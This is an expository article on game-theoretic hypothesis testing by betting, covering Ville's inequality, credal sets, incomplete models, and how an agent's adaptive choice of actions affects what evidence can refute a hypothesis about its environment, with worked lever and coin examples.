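# Refuting hypotheses about environments that respond to the agent's actions

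## What does it mean to refute a hypothesis by betting against it?

Testing by betting is a way to judge probabilistic hypotheses. No single outcome, not even a dry day, can disprove a forecast of a 90 per cent chance of rain, but a long record can be evidence against the forecaster. In *Testing by betting*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (2021) describes how to turn that record into a number. A tester treats each forecast as an offer of bets at the matching odds, accepts some of the offers with imaginary money, and tracks the balance. A tester who starts with one dollar, never adds more, and holds 1,000 dollars after a year or two has convincing evidence that the forecasts are bad.

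The method descends from work on gambling strategies that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Since about 2017 it has grown into an active branch of statistics. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys this research. The method also suits a problem in learning theory, where an agent must learn about a world that it can describe only in part, and where its actions change what it observes. The tools are easiest to understand in the case of an observer whose choices affect nothing.

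### From rare events to bets

A probability by itself does not rule out any outcome. Cournot's principle, the traditional link between probabilities and facts, is that an event of very small probability, picked out in advance, will not happen. If it does happen, that counts against the theory that made it so improbable. Augustin Cournot argued in 1843 that only this principle gives probability theory objective content, as *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) recounts. The mathematician Paul Lévy called it probability's only bridge to reality, according to *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024).

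An improbable event has to be picked out in advance to count against a hypothesis, because improbable events happen all the time. Somebody wins the lottery, for example, even though each ticket had a tiny chance. Shafer raises this difficulty in *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*. A bet automatically picks out the event in advance, because nobody can place one after the result is out.

The game goes in rounds. Given the observations so far, the hypothesis fixes a probability for each possible next observation $x$. A bettor, whom the literature calls Sceptic, then picks a payoff $S(x)$ that is never negative and whose expected value under the hypothesis is 1. That makes 1 the fair price of the payoff, and Sceptic spends all the current capital on it. When the observation arrives, the capital changes by the factor $S(x)$. Starting from 1, Sceptic has after $t$ rounds

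$$K_t = S_1(x_1)\,S_2(x_2)\cdots S_t(x_t).$$

Sceptic may choose only payoffs that are never negative, so Sceptic can go broke but never into debt. Spending everything each round loses no generality, because a cautious bettor can choose a payoff with a constant part, which amounts to keeping that money. Sceptic may also change plans at any point, skip rounds, or stop.

Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, states the rule of interpretation as a principle in its own right: if a bettor starts with one unit of money and never adds to it, the more the bettor has at the end, the stronger the case against the forecaster. Cournot's principle is the special case with a single all-or-nothing bet. If the bettor stakes the whole unit at fair odds on an event to which the hypothesis gives probability $\alpha$, the bet pays $1/\alpha$ if the event happens and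 nothing otherwise. Ending with 20 units is therefore as strong evidence against the hypothesis as the occurrence of a 5 per cent event specified in advance.

The score must count the money staked on every bet, including the lost ones. Suppose a scientist tests twenty factors at the 5 per cent level, staking one dollar on each, and only the twentieth test succeeds. That test pays her 20 dollars, but she staked 20 in total, so Shafer scores the whole search at 1, which is no evidence at all. She could have done better with milder bets, carrying her capital from one test to the next, because twenty small gains can multiply into a large one.

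### Ville's inequality and the threshold

If the hypothesis is true, Sceptic's expected capital is 1 at every date, and Markov's inequality then caps the chance of holding $1/\alpha$ or more on any one date at $\alpha$. Sceptic, though, looks at the balance every day and would like to stop on a good one. Ordinary significance tests break down under that sort of peeking. Betting survives it, thanks to Ville's inequality:

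$$P\big(K_t \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

To prove this, suppose Sceptic stops betting when the capital first reaches $1/\alpha$. Stopping is a legitimate strategy, so the expected capital at any date $T$ is still 1. The runs that reached the threshold by $T$ contribute at least $1/\alpha$ times their probability to that expectation, and the other runs contribute at least 0. The probability of reaching the threshold by $T$ is therefore at most $\alpha$. This holds for every $T$, so it also holds for an unlimited run.

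A hypothesis is refuted at level $\alpha$ once a bettor, at odds that are fair or unfavourable under the hypothesis, has capital of at least $1/\alpha$. The threshold is $1/\alpha$ because this keeps the probability of refuting a true hypothesis to at most $\alpha$. Since a true hypothesis can still be refuted, refutation is weaker than disproof.

Shafer cautions that the inequality, as a theorem, cannot by itself justify discarding a theory. The principle that a bettor's gains discredit a theory has to come from outside the mathematics. He also measures evidence by the bettor's final capital, because a gambler who once had 20 and then lost it no longer has the money. This makes little difference for a yes-or-no test, because the bettor can stop once the capital reaches the threshold.

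How much does the inequality give away? de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, replace it by an exact equation. For a threshold $b$ and a horizon of $N$ rounds,

$$1 = b\,P(\text{threshold reached by } N) + V + D + R.$$

Here $V$ is the expected overshoot, the amount by which capital exceeds $b$ when it crosses; $D$ is the expected capital lost to unfavourable odds before any crossing; and $R$ is the expected capital left at time $N$ on runs that never crossed. All three are at least zero, and dropping them gives Ville's inequality. With double-or-nothing bets on a fair coin and $b = 3$, for example, capital can only be 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it passes 3 by landing on 4, which happens with probability 1/4. The bound from Ville's inequality is 1/3, and the difference is entirely due to overshoot.

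The gap matters for power. In one of their examples the hypothesis is a fair coin, Sceptic bets as though the success rate were 0.9, and capital reaches 20 within 50 tosses with probability 3.5 per cent instead of the permitted 5. Someone who commits to stopping at toss 50 could lower the threshold to about 16.66, but may lose the 5 per cent guarantee by carrying on. Some lower thresholds stay valid however long the betting continues, but finding one takes a calculation specific to the bet, and if the hypothesis covers many distributions, the calculation has to work for all of them. The threshold $1/\alpha$ needs no such calculation, which is a strong reason to use it when the observer has no fixed end date.

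### A coin with an exaggerated success rate

Suppose that, according to some hypothesis, a coin succeeds with probability at least 0.8 on every toss. The true probability is 0.5. Sceptic makes a bet that multiplies capital by 2.5 on a failure and by 0.625 on a success.

Is the bet allowed? If the success probability is $p$, the expected factor is

$$0.625\,p + 2.5\,(1-p) = 2.5 - 1.875\,p.$$

This is exactly 1 at $p = 0.8$, 0.8125 at $p = 0.9$, and 0.625 at $p = 1$. So the bet is fair in the case most favourable to Sceptic, and Sceptic loses money on average in all the others. Someone who believes the hypothesis therefore has no reason to object to selling the bet.

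Under the true probability the expected factor is 1.5625, but the quantity to watch in a long series of multiplied bets is the expected logarithm:

$$0.5\ln 2.5 + 0.5\ln 0.625 \approx 0.223.$$

Capital therefore grows at about 0.223 nats per toss (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so one nat is a factor of $e$). Reaching 20 takes $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ nats, or about $3.00/0.223 \approx 13.4$ tosses. Seven failures and seven successes, for example, give a capital of 22.7. The actual number of tosses can vary a good deal by luck. If the first four tosses are all failures, capital has already reached 39. The average wait is a little longer than 13.4 tosses because capital usually lands somewhat above 20 instead of exactly on it.

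Now suppose the true probability is 0.8, so the hypothesis holds. Expected capital stays at 1 because a few very lucky runs keep the average up, but in a typical run log capital falls by about 0.193 nats per toss. By Ville's inequality, the chance that capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. It is also more than 2 per cent. Capital is below 20 just before the crossing, and one toss multiplies it by at most 2.5, so it lands below 50. The identity of de la Peña and colleagues then puts the probability above 1/50.

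The numbers 2.5 and 0.625 are the ratios of the probabilities under the truth to those under the nearest case of the hypothesis, $0.5/0.2$ for failure and $0.5/0.8$ for success. Shafer shows that every bet is a likelihood ratio for some alternative, and that the ratio built from the true distribution has the highest expected logarithm. That expected logarithm is the bet's growth rate, and it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard it is to mistake one distribution for another. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) generalizes the coin calculation by showing that, as $\alpha$ shrinks, the number of observations suitable tests need is about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the divergence from the truth to the nearest member of the hypothesis.

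Maximising the expected payoff itself would be a mistake. A bettor could put everything on failure, which would multiply their wealth by either 5 or 0. The expected factor under the truth would be 2.5, above 1.5625, but the first success would reduce the bettor's wealth to zero, and it would stay there whatever the later evidence. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm".

Sceptic seldom knows the true success rate in advance. If it were 0.75, the bet above would lose about 0.12 nats per toss, and even the best possible bet would gain only 0.0074 nats per toss, so it would take about 400 tosses to reach 20. The standard remedy is to divide the starting stake among many alternatives and let each part grow on its own. If a tenth of the stake follows the 2.5-or-0.625 bet, that part has to grow to 200 times its starting size before the total is sure to reach 20. At a true rate of 0.5,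 this raises the wait from about 13 tosses to about 24. The extra delay depends on the logarithm of the share and is usually tolerable.

### Hypotheses that fix only a set of distributions

The claim "at least 0.8" allows the success probability to be any value from 0.8 to 1, and to change from toss to toss. It specifies a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which may be the actual one. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. A partial hypothesis assigns a credal set to each situation where an ordinary hypothesis would assign a single distribution. It is true if the actual distribution always lies in the assigned set. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once. For example, "at least 0.4" and "at most 0.6" are both true of a fair coin.

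To bet against a credal set $C$, Sceptic needs a non-negative payoff with

$$E_p[S(x)] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } p \in C.$$

Capital built from such payoffs stays the same or falls on average whichever member is in force, even if a different member is chosen each round. Ville's inequality then holds for every distribution compatible with the hypothesis, which is how *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states it. The same condition can also be stated in terms of prices. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) connects the betting game with an older theory in which a person names separate buying and selling prices for an uncertain reward. For a ticket that pays 1 if the coin succeeds, the hypothesis "at least 0.8" gives a lower price of 0.8 and an upper price of 1. Sceptic may sell at the lower price or buy at the upper. In the example, Sceptic sells 1.875 tickets at 0.8 each.

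If there are finitely many possible observations, a profitable bet exists whenever the true distribution $q$ lies outside $C$. Because $C$ is closed and convex, a hyperplane separates it from $q$, so some function $f$ of the observation and some number $c$ satisfy $E_p[f] \le c$ for all $p$ in $C$ and $E_q[f] > c$. Sceptic can use the payoff $1 + \lambda(f - c)$, with a positive $\lambda$ small enough to keep the payoff above zero. Its expected value is at most 1 under every member of $C$ and more than 1 under $q$, and for small enough $\lambda$ its expected logarithm under $q$ is also positive. So if a hypothesis is wrong about the next observation by a fixed amount in every round, a bettor who knows which payoff to choose can expect to profit in every round.

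This fails without convexity. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin's success rate is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. Expected payoff is a linear function of the rate, so a payoff with expectation at most 1 at both 1/4 and 3/4 also has expectation at most 1 at 1/2, and Sceptic can never get rich betting on a fair coin. If the rate may jump between the two ranges from toss to toss, this is the correct result, because a coin whose rate jumps at random between 1/4 and 3/4 is indistinguishable from a fair one. If the rate must stay in one range, Sceptic can play two games in parallel, one against each range, and report the smaller of the two balances. Ramdas and colleagues describe this method for hypotheses so broad that no single game has a winning strategy. An example is exchangeability, the claim that the order of the observations carries no information.

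The largest credal set contains all distributions. For every observation $x$, it includes the distribution that makes $x$ certain, and for that distribution the condition reduces to $S(x) \le 1$. No observation can therefore raise Sceptic's capital, which stays at or below 1. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) proves the corresponding result for yes-or-no outcomes with the forecast "somewhere between 0 and 1". A hypothesis that allows everything is always true and can never be refuted. Widening the credal sets makes a hypothesis safer from Sceptic but less informative to anyone who relies on it.

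### Hypotheses that bet against a market

Bettors can also bet on behalf of the hypotheses, against someone else's forecasts. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Vanessa Kosoy (2017) uses this arrangement to build a forecaster that learns partial hypotheses, which she calls incomplete models. Each model is a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences. The observer has a countable list of these models and suspects that the source of the observations satisfies one or more of them.

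Her leading example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before. The first bit of each pair may follow any rule, even one far too complicated for the forecaster to represent. Ordinary Bayesian forecasting starts from a list of complete distributions and requires the true one, or something close to it, to be on the list. The forecaster would therefore need a good model of the unpredictable first bits just to learn that the second bits repeat them.

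In Kosoy's construction, the forecaster acts as a market. After each observation it announces a probability distribution over all possible futures, and anyone can buy a bet at its expected payoff under that distribution. Each partial hypothesis has one gambler for every degree of tolerance. A gambler doesn't bet while the forecast is within its tolerance of the hypothesis. When the forecast is further away, the gambler buys a bet whose expected profit is positive under every distribution the hypothesis allows. The infinite-sequence version of the separation argument above shows that such a bet exists.

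The market sets its prices so that the gamblers together cannot profit, whatever the next observations are. A fixed-point theorem shows that such prices exist even though the bets depend on the prices. For any combined bet that varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast puts all its probability on the futures in which the bet pays the most. The price of the bet then equals its highest possible payoff, so the buyers cannot make a profit.

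Each gambler has a limited budget, and the construction weights the budgets so that their sum is finite. If the gamblers jointly never profit and their total losses are bounded, no single gambler can win without limit. But if a hypothesis is true and the forecasts keep straying from it, its gambler wins without limit with probability 1. The forecasts therefore converge, with probability 1, to every true hypothesis on the list, which is Kosoy's theorem.

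In the paired-bits example, suppose the market gives the repetition a probability of 0.7. A gambler who pays 0.7 for a ticket on it collects 1, a profit of 0.3 each time. If the price stayed at or below 0.7 for infinitely many pairs, these sure gains would be unbounded, which the market's rule forbids. The price therefore has to rise towards 1. The same is true for tickets on any fixed number of pairs ahead. The forecaster learns nothing about the first bit of each pair, and the theorem holds even if an opponent who reads the forecasts chooses those bits.

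Other partial hypotheses restrict the observation instead of the timing. Under one of Kosoy's, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and each value has probability at least 0.1. This describes any process seen through a sensor that outputs uniform noise 30 per cent of the time.

Rejecting a false hypothesis at a stated level of error requires someone to bet against it, which the market does not do. In Sceptic's game, an outsider bets at the hypothesis's odds, and the outsider's wealth counts as evidence against it. In the market, the hypothesis's own gambler bets at odds that come from elsewhere. Unlimited losses for that gambler would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, because they have probability zero if it is true, but the gambler for a false hypothesis may never suffer them. For example, if the list contains only one hypothesis and the market always forecasts some member of that hypothesis,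 its gambler has no bets to make, and this can continue however badly the hypothesis fits the data. The theorem ensures that the market does not neglect true hypotheses, but it does not bound the speed of convergence or the computing time.

### Agents, policies, environments and regret

At each step, an agent takes an action $a$ from a fixed set and then receives an observation $o$. The history $h$ is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action after any history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ of each observation after any history and action. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over histories, but neither does so alone. A passive observer is the special case of an agent with only one available action.

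A partial hypothesis about an environment assigns a credal set to each history and action. Each assignment is a conditional claim that if the agent takes that action after that history, the probability distribution of the next observation lies in that set.

To measure how well an agent does, we assign each step a reward, a number that depends on the history. In a fully specified environment, regret is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy over the same number of steps. It measures how much reward the agent loses because it did not know the environment from the start.

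A partial hypothesis doesn't fully specify the environment, so we compare policies by their worst-case expected reward. An imaginary adversary picks the actual distribution from each credal set to minimize the agent's expected reward. The guaranteed value of the hypothesis is the highest expected reward that any policy can secure against this adversary, and regret is the guaranteed value minus the expected reward that the agent's own policy secures.

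Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives 1 with probability at least 0.8, the second with probability exactly 0.5. Pulling the first lever every time achieves the guaranteed value of 800 over 1,000 pulls. An agent that spends 30 of its pulls on the second lever secures $970 \times 0.8 + 30 \times 0.5 = 791$, so its regret is 9.

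## How does the test work when the agent chooses the actions?

The agent's actions determine which bets Sceptic can place. If the agent pulls the first of two levers, Sceptic can bet on what that lever gives, but nobody finds out what the second would have given. The agent may also choose levers based on earlier results, so its record can be a very lopsided sample. Many statistical methods give wrong results on such data, but the betting test's guarantee still holds, and the proof is only a few lines long.

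### One round of the game

Each round starts from a history $h$ and from Sceptic's current capital $K$, which is 1 at the outset. It then goes as follows.

1. The agent picks an action $a$ according to its policy, which may involve randomness.
2. The hypothesis assigns a credal set $C(h,a)$ to that action after that history.
3. Sceptic picks a payoff $S_a(o)$ that is never negative and satisfies $E_p[S_a(o)] \le 1$ for every $p$ in $C(h,a)$.
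4. The adversary picks a distribution from $C(h,a)$. (If the hypothesis is false, the actual distribution may lie outside the set.)
5. The environment produces an observation $o$ with the probabilities given by that distribution.
6. Sceptic's capital changes from $K$ to $K\,S_a(o)$, and the action and the observation join the history.

Sceptic can be an outsider who reads the record, or the agent itself, keeping accounts as it acts. Sceptic may also write down a payoff for every possible action before the agent moves, and then only the payoff for the chosen action takes effect. In every case, Sceptic must fix the payoff before the observation arrives.

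*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies the same kind of round, with a convex set of distributions for each action but no bettor.

In the two-lever example, the success probability under the hypothesis is at least 0.8 for the first lever and exactly 0.5 for the second. On the first lever, Sceptic reuses the earlier coin bet, which multiplies capital by 2.5 after a 0 and by 0.625 after a 1. On the second, Sceptic's bet multiplies capital by 1.5 after a 1 and by 0.5 after a 0. Suppose the agent starts with the first lever and switches whenever it gets a 0. The first lever gives 0, which takes capital from 1 to 2.5. The agent switches, and the second lever gives 1 and then 0, so capital rises to 3.75 and falls to 1.875. The agent returns to the first lever and gets a 1, which reduces capital to about 1.17. After these four rounds, there is almost no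 evidence against the hypothesis.

The condition on payoffs has to hold for each action separately, because the hypothesis assigns no probabilities to the agent's actions. For example, a payoff could be 1.5 whenever the agent pulls the first lever and 0.5 whenever it pulls the second, regardless of the reward. This payoff would average 1 if the agent chose its lever by tossing a fair coin. But if the agent always pulled the first lever, Sceptic would get rich from a bet on the agent's behaviour, without producing any evidence about the levers.

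### Validity under every policy

Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, and let $p_a$ be the distribution that the adversary picks if the agent takes $a$. If the hypothesis is true, Sceptic's expected capital at the end of the round, given the history, is

$$K \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, E_{p_a}[S_a(o)] \;\le\; K \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = K.$$

Each expected payoff is at most 1, so their weighted average is at most 1 whatever the weights are. Capital therefore never rises on average. It also never falls below zero, so it is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that Sceptic ever refutes a true hypothesis at level $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

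The policy enters this calculation only through the weights, which drop out. The chance of a false refutation therefore stays at or below $\alpha$ whether the agent pursues rewards, repeats itself, acts at random or changes strategy halfway. This holds even if the agent tries to discredit a true hypothesis by pulling whichever lever looks most likely to produce evidence against it and stopping as soon as Sceptic is ahead.

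Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* for an experimenter who picks at random which of several hypotheses to sample next, with probabilities that depend on the data so far. They keep a separate account for each hypothesis, and an account's factor is 1 in any round where the experimenter samples a different hypothesis. They require the choice to be non-anticipating, meaning it may use past data and independent randomness but no information about the coming outcome.

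### The policy cancels from likelihood ratios

The same fact shows up in the probabilities of whole histories. For an environment $\mu$ and a policy $\pi$, the probability of a history of $t$ rounds is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})\,\mu(o_i \mid h_{i-1}, a_i),$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the history before round $i$. A second environment $\nu$ with the same agent gives the same expression with $\nu$ in place of $\mu$. In the ratio of the two, every factor of $\pi$ appears once above the line and once below, and what remains is

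$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\nu(o_i \mid h_{i-1}, a_i)}{\mu(o_i \mid h_{i-1}, a_i)}.$$

This is also the capital of a Sceptic who tests $\mu$ by making a bet in each round with payoff $\nu(o \mid h,a)/\mu(o \mid h,a)$, which has expected value at most 1 under $\mu$. The cancellation is routine in the theory of bandits, learning problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several levers. *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (2026) applies it to any policy that depends only on the past. For levers with rewards of 0 or 1, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reduces the ratio to a product of one reward ratio per round.

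Suppose that the first lever succeeds with probability 0.8 under $\mu$ and 0.5 under $\nu$, and that the second lever succeeds with probability 0.5 under both. In the four rounds above, the first lever gave 0, the second gave 1 and 0, and the first gave 1, so the ratio is $2.5 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.625 = 1.5625$. The agent in that example chose its levers by switching after every 0. An agent that had fixed the same order of levers in advance and seen the same observations would have equally strong evidence.

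### What the hypothesis can leave open

A hypothesis about the environment therefore needs no probabilities for the agent's actions. *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (Shafer, 2023) illustrates this with quantum mechanics. An observer chooses an experiment, and physics does not predict which one. The theory then gives probabilities for the experiment's result, and Sceptic bets on that result.

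Traditional theory makes this harder to express because it starts from one probability distribution over everything that could happen. Suppose a research team designs its second experiment after seeing the result of the first. The team might have designed a different experiment if the first result had been different, so a distribution that covers the whole project would have to include the team's deliberations. The statistician Philip Dawid argued decades ago that what a team would have done after a different result should not matter. Shafer found the idea appealing, but some statisticians found it confusing, and in his experience some mathematicians still hold that the team is testing a huge, partly unspecified distribution that covers its conduct. This issue does not arise in the betting game, because Sceptic bets only on the next observation, at odds that are known by then.

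Shafer also thinks it careless to cite Ville's inequality to justify improvising, since the theorem concerns a probability distribution and a betting strategy that are both fixed at the start. The proof above partly answers him because it covers every policy, so nobody has to know which one the agent is following. But it assumes that the agent's choices have probabilities, known or not. Anyone who doubts that free choices have probabilities can rely instead on Shafer's principle that a bettor's gains discredit the forecaster, which does not require that assumption.

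Appel and Kosoy also allow the environment's distribution for each action to change from round to round and to depend on what the agent has done. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it can be described only by a set of distributions, and their behaviour may depend on their earlier dealings with the robot.

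Such reactions cannot help Sceptic against a true hypothesis. If the agent pulls the first lever three times and the adversary sets the success probability to 0.8, then 0.9, then 1, Sceptic's expected final capital is about 0.51. An adversary trying to maximize Sceptic's expected capital could do no better than to choose 0.8 every time, which keeps expected capital at 1. This is true even if the adversary sees Sceptic's current capital and bet before choosing. An environment that reacts to the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would have done in other circumstances, is a harder case.

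### From false refutations to power

*Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) develops the theory for a statistician who samples one of several arms in each round. An arm is any option that can yield data, such as a lever or a drug dose. In the paper's main example, a company tests the hypothesis that none of several versions of a treatment works. Each patient receives one version, so nobody observes how that patient would have done on the others.

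Their Proposition 2.6 concerns a bet whose expected payoff, given the past, is at most 1 on every arm if the hypothesis is true. Sceptic's capital is then a nonnegative supermartingale under any rule that chooses arms from past data, so the limit on false rejections holds. It holds even if the rule uses the past results of arms that nobody sampled, which no real experimenter would know. The proposition assumes that the results of successive rounds are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but its proof uses only the bound on the expected payoff given the past. The argument therefore also covers an adversary that changes the distribution from round to round.

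Sandoval and colleagues conclude that adaptive choice adds little difficulty to the control of false rejections. The hard part is power, the ability to reject a hypothesis that is false, and here the agent's policy matters a great deal. If $\nu$ is the true environment and Sceptic bets the likelihood ratio against $\mu$, the expected logarithm of capital after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_a E_\nu[N_a(T)]\,D_a,$$

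where $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the agent takes action $a$ and $D_a$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two environments' distributions for that action. The formula applies when each action has a fixed distribution in each environment. *Improved Analysis of Adaptive Task Allocation and Non-Stationary Processing Times* (2026) proves a version for tasks shared out among workers with random delays, and calls the result standard. The allocation rule is the same in both environments, so the choice of workers adds nothing to the sum. All the evidence comes from the delays.

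In the lever example, $D_a$ is 0.223 nats for the first lever and zero for the second. An agent that pulls the first lever 50 times out of 100 raises the logarithm of Sceptic's capital by 11.2 nats on average. One that pulls it only ten times raises it by 2.2 nats, less than the 3.00 needed to reach a capital of 20. Both agents run the same 5 per cent risk of refuting a true hypothesis, but the second will often fail to refute a false one. Sandoval and colleagues design an algorithm that looks for the lever on which capital grows fastest.

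An experimenter may want to judge each arm separately instead of testing a claim about all of them. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) gives every arm its own hypothesis and bettor. It separates the choice of what to sample from the summary of the evidence, so its control of false discoveries holds for any exploration rule and any stopping rule. It also holds when several agents sample the same arms, whether they cooperate or compete. The paper gives no comparable guarantee about how many of the false hypotheses the experimenter will reject, because that depends on the problem.

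### Averages on the same data

An ordinary average is not robust in this way. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and tosses it again only if the first toss succeeds. To test the claim that the coin is fair, Sceptic bets on each toss, multiplying capital by 1.5 after a success and by 0.5 after a failure.

| Record | Probability | Average success rate | Sceptic's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
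| Success, failure | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Success, success | 1/4 | 1 | 2.25 |
| **Expected value** | | **0.375** | **1** |

The expected average is 0.375, although the coin succeeds half the time. The average is biased because it divides by the number of tosses, which depends on the results. After a first failure the agent stops, so the average is 0, while a first success is averaged with a second toss. Without the division there is no bias, since the expected number of successes, 0.75, is half the expected number of tosses, 1.5. Sceptic's capital involves no such division, and its expected value stays at 1.

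Learning agents behave much like this coin-tosser, because they return to options that have given high rewards and abandon those that have not. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains the resulting bias. If an option does well by luck at first, the agent keeps sampling it and its average moves back towards the true value, but if it does badly by luck, the agent moves on and the average stays too low.

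The bias can also be upward. If the agent tosses again only after a failure, the expected average is 0.625. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that favouring options with good results pushes averages down, while stopping on a good result, or choosing which option to report because its results look good, pushes them up. An analyst who does all three may not know whether the average is biased upward or downward. Sceptic's expected capital is 1 in each case, provided the bet on the reported option was not itself chosen because it had succeeded.

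The size of the bias depends on the algorithm. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates it for UCB1, an algorithm that adds a bonus to each lever's average reward, larger for levers tried less often, and pulls the lever with the highest total. The bias is worst when several levers tie for best. With two equally good levers and rewards of standard deviation 1, each average is about 0.13 standard errors too low after 1,000 rounds and still about 0.10 too low after a million, according to the leading term of the paper's formula. An ordinary one-sided test of whether such a lever is worse than some stated value therefore rejects too often, and the excess shrinks extremely slowly as the rounds increase. The leading errors cancel in two-sided tests.

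*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which averages still converge to the true mean. Betting, however, gives a guaranteed error rate at every moment. For a lever with an unknown, constant success rate, we run a separate bettor against each candidate rate and keep a list of the candidates that no bettor has refuted. The true rate stays on the list forever with probability at least $1-\alpha$, because only the bettor against the true rate can remove it.

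### Ways to lose the guarantee

The results above require Sceptic to choose the bet before seeing the outcome. A bettor who waits for a fair coin to land, and then claims to have backed the side that came up, multiplies capital by 1.5 every time. After eight tosses the capital is 25.6 times its starting value, so this bettor is certain to "refute" a fair coin at the 5 per cent level. Sceptic can choose the bet after seeing the action, because the payoff condition holds for each action.

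The agent must not see the outcome in advance either. Suppose the machine determines each result of the first lever before the agent moves, with an 80 per cent chance of success, and the agent can see the result. If it pulls the lever only when the result will be a failure, Sceptic's capital reaches 39 after four pulls. The machine still sets the result to success 80 per cent of the time, but every pull this agent makes fails. The hypothesis is about what follows the agent's action, so it is false for an agent that peeks. If the record leaves out the peeking, a reader will wrongly attribute the failures to the lever.

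Selective reporting does similar damage. Suppose an agent has 20 levers, with a true hypothesis about each, and Sceptic runs a separate account on each lever, starting with 1. Each account has up to a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. If the accounts are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 20 can be as high as 64 per cent, and reporting only that account would be badly misleading. Under Shafer's rule that every stake counts, the 20 accounts must together hold 400 to count as a twentyfold gain.

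Xu and colleagues, and later Lin and colleagues, use a rule that lowers the threshold for rejection when many accounts are large. With 20 hypotheses and a 5 per cent level, the rule rejects a single hypothesis only if its account reaches 400, but it rejects five if their accounts all reach 80. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of true hypotheses among those rejected, to at most 5 per cent, however the agent's choices have made the accounts depend on one another. An earlier method, which used p-values instead of bets, had to correct for that dependence, and by the formula that Xu and colleagues quote, it had to run at a nominal level of about 0.9 per cent to guarantee the same 5 per cent limit.

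## Why can a claim about an untried action not be refuted?

If an agent never pulls the second of two levers, a hypothesis can assign that lever any success rate without being refuted, because Sceptic never gets a result to bet on. More generally, for every betting strategy and every length of record, a hypothesis that is wrong only about actions the agent never takes is as safe from refutation as a true one.

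### Copying a bettor

Given a policy, a history is reachable if the policy gives positive probability to each action in it at the point where that action occurs. Let $G$ and $H$ be two partial hypotheses that assign the same credal set whenever the history is reachable and the policy might take the action next, but may disagree everywhere else. Then for every bettor against $G$, there is a bettor against $H$ with the same capital in every round.

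To prove this, let $S_{h,a}$ be the payoff that the bettor against $G$ picks after history $h$ and action $a$. The twin picks

$$T_{h,a}(o) = \begin{cases} S_{h,a}(o) & \text{if } G \text{ and } H \text{ assign the same credal set to } (h,a),\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rules of the game permit these bets against $H$. Where the credal sets coincide, $S_{h,a}$ has an expected value of at most 1 under every member, since it was a permitted bet against $G$. Everywhere else the twin keeps its capital unchanged. Both bettors start with capital 1, and the policy leads only to situations where the hypotheses agree, so every round multiplies both capitals by the same factor and they stay equal. If the first bettor refutes $G$ at level $\alpha$, the twin therefore refutes $H$ at the same level in the same round. The argument also works with $G$ and $H$ swapped, so no evidence gathered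 by following the policy can refute one hypothesis without refuting the other.

Now suppose $G$ is right about everything the policy can lead to but wrong about something else. Let $H$ keep $G$'s credal sets wherever the policy can lead and allow all distributions everywhere else. $H$ is true, so a bettor refutes it at level $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the policy. By the copying argument, the same limit applies to $G$ under this policy. For example, suppose the second lever always pays under $G$ but never pays in fact, and the agent pulls only the first lever, about which $G$ is right. A 5 per cent test then refutes $G$ in at most 5 per cent of runs, even if the agent keeps pulling for ever.

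Other statistical methods cannot refute such a claim either. If two fully specified environments agree on everything the policy can lead to, every history has the same probability in both, because the policy contributes a factor of zero wherever the environments' own factors differ. Any test therefore gives the same results with the same probabilities in both environments. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a version of this for data from a policy that never takes some action in certain situations. The data fit two different effects of that action equally well, and more data from the same policy do not help. The two remedies are to give the action a positive probability in those situations or to assume something that ties its effects to those of actions the policy does take.

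### Bundled claims

Most hypotheses are about many actions at once, and Sceptic can refute a whole hypothesis by refuting one part of it. Suppose the hypothesis is that both levers succeed at least 80 per cent of the time, but the first succeeds only half the time, and the agent pulls only that one. With the usual bet on the first lever, Sceptic refutes the whole hypothesis at the 5 per cent level after about 13 pulls.

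The drug company in Sandoval and colleagues' work tests a bundle of this kind, containing a claim for each version of the treatment that it doesn't work. Strong results from one version are enough to reject the bundle. The company may then conclude that at least one version works, but it has learned nothing about the versions that no patient received.

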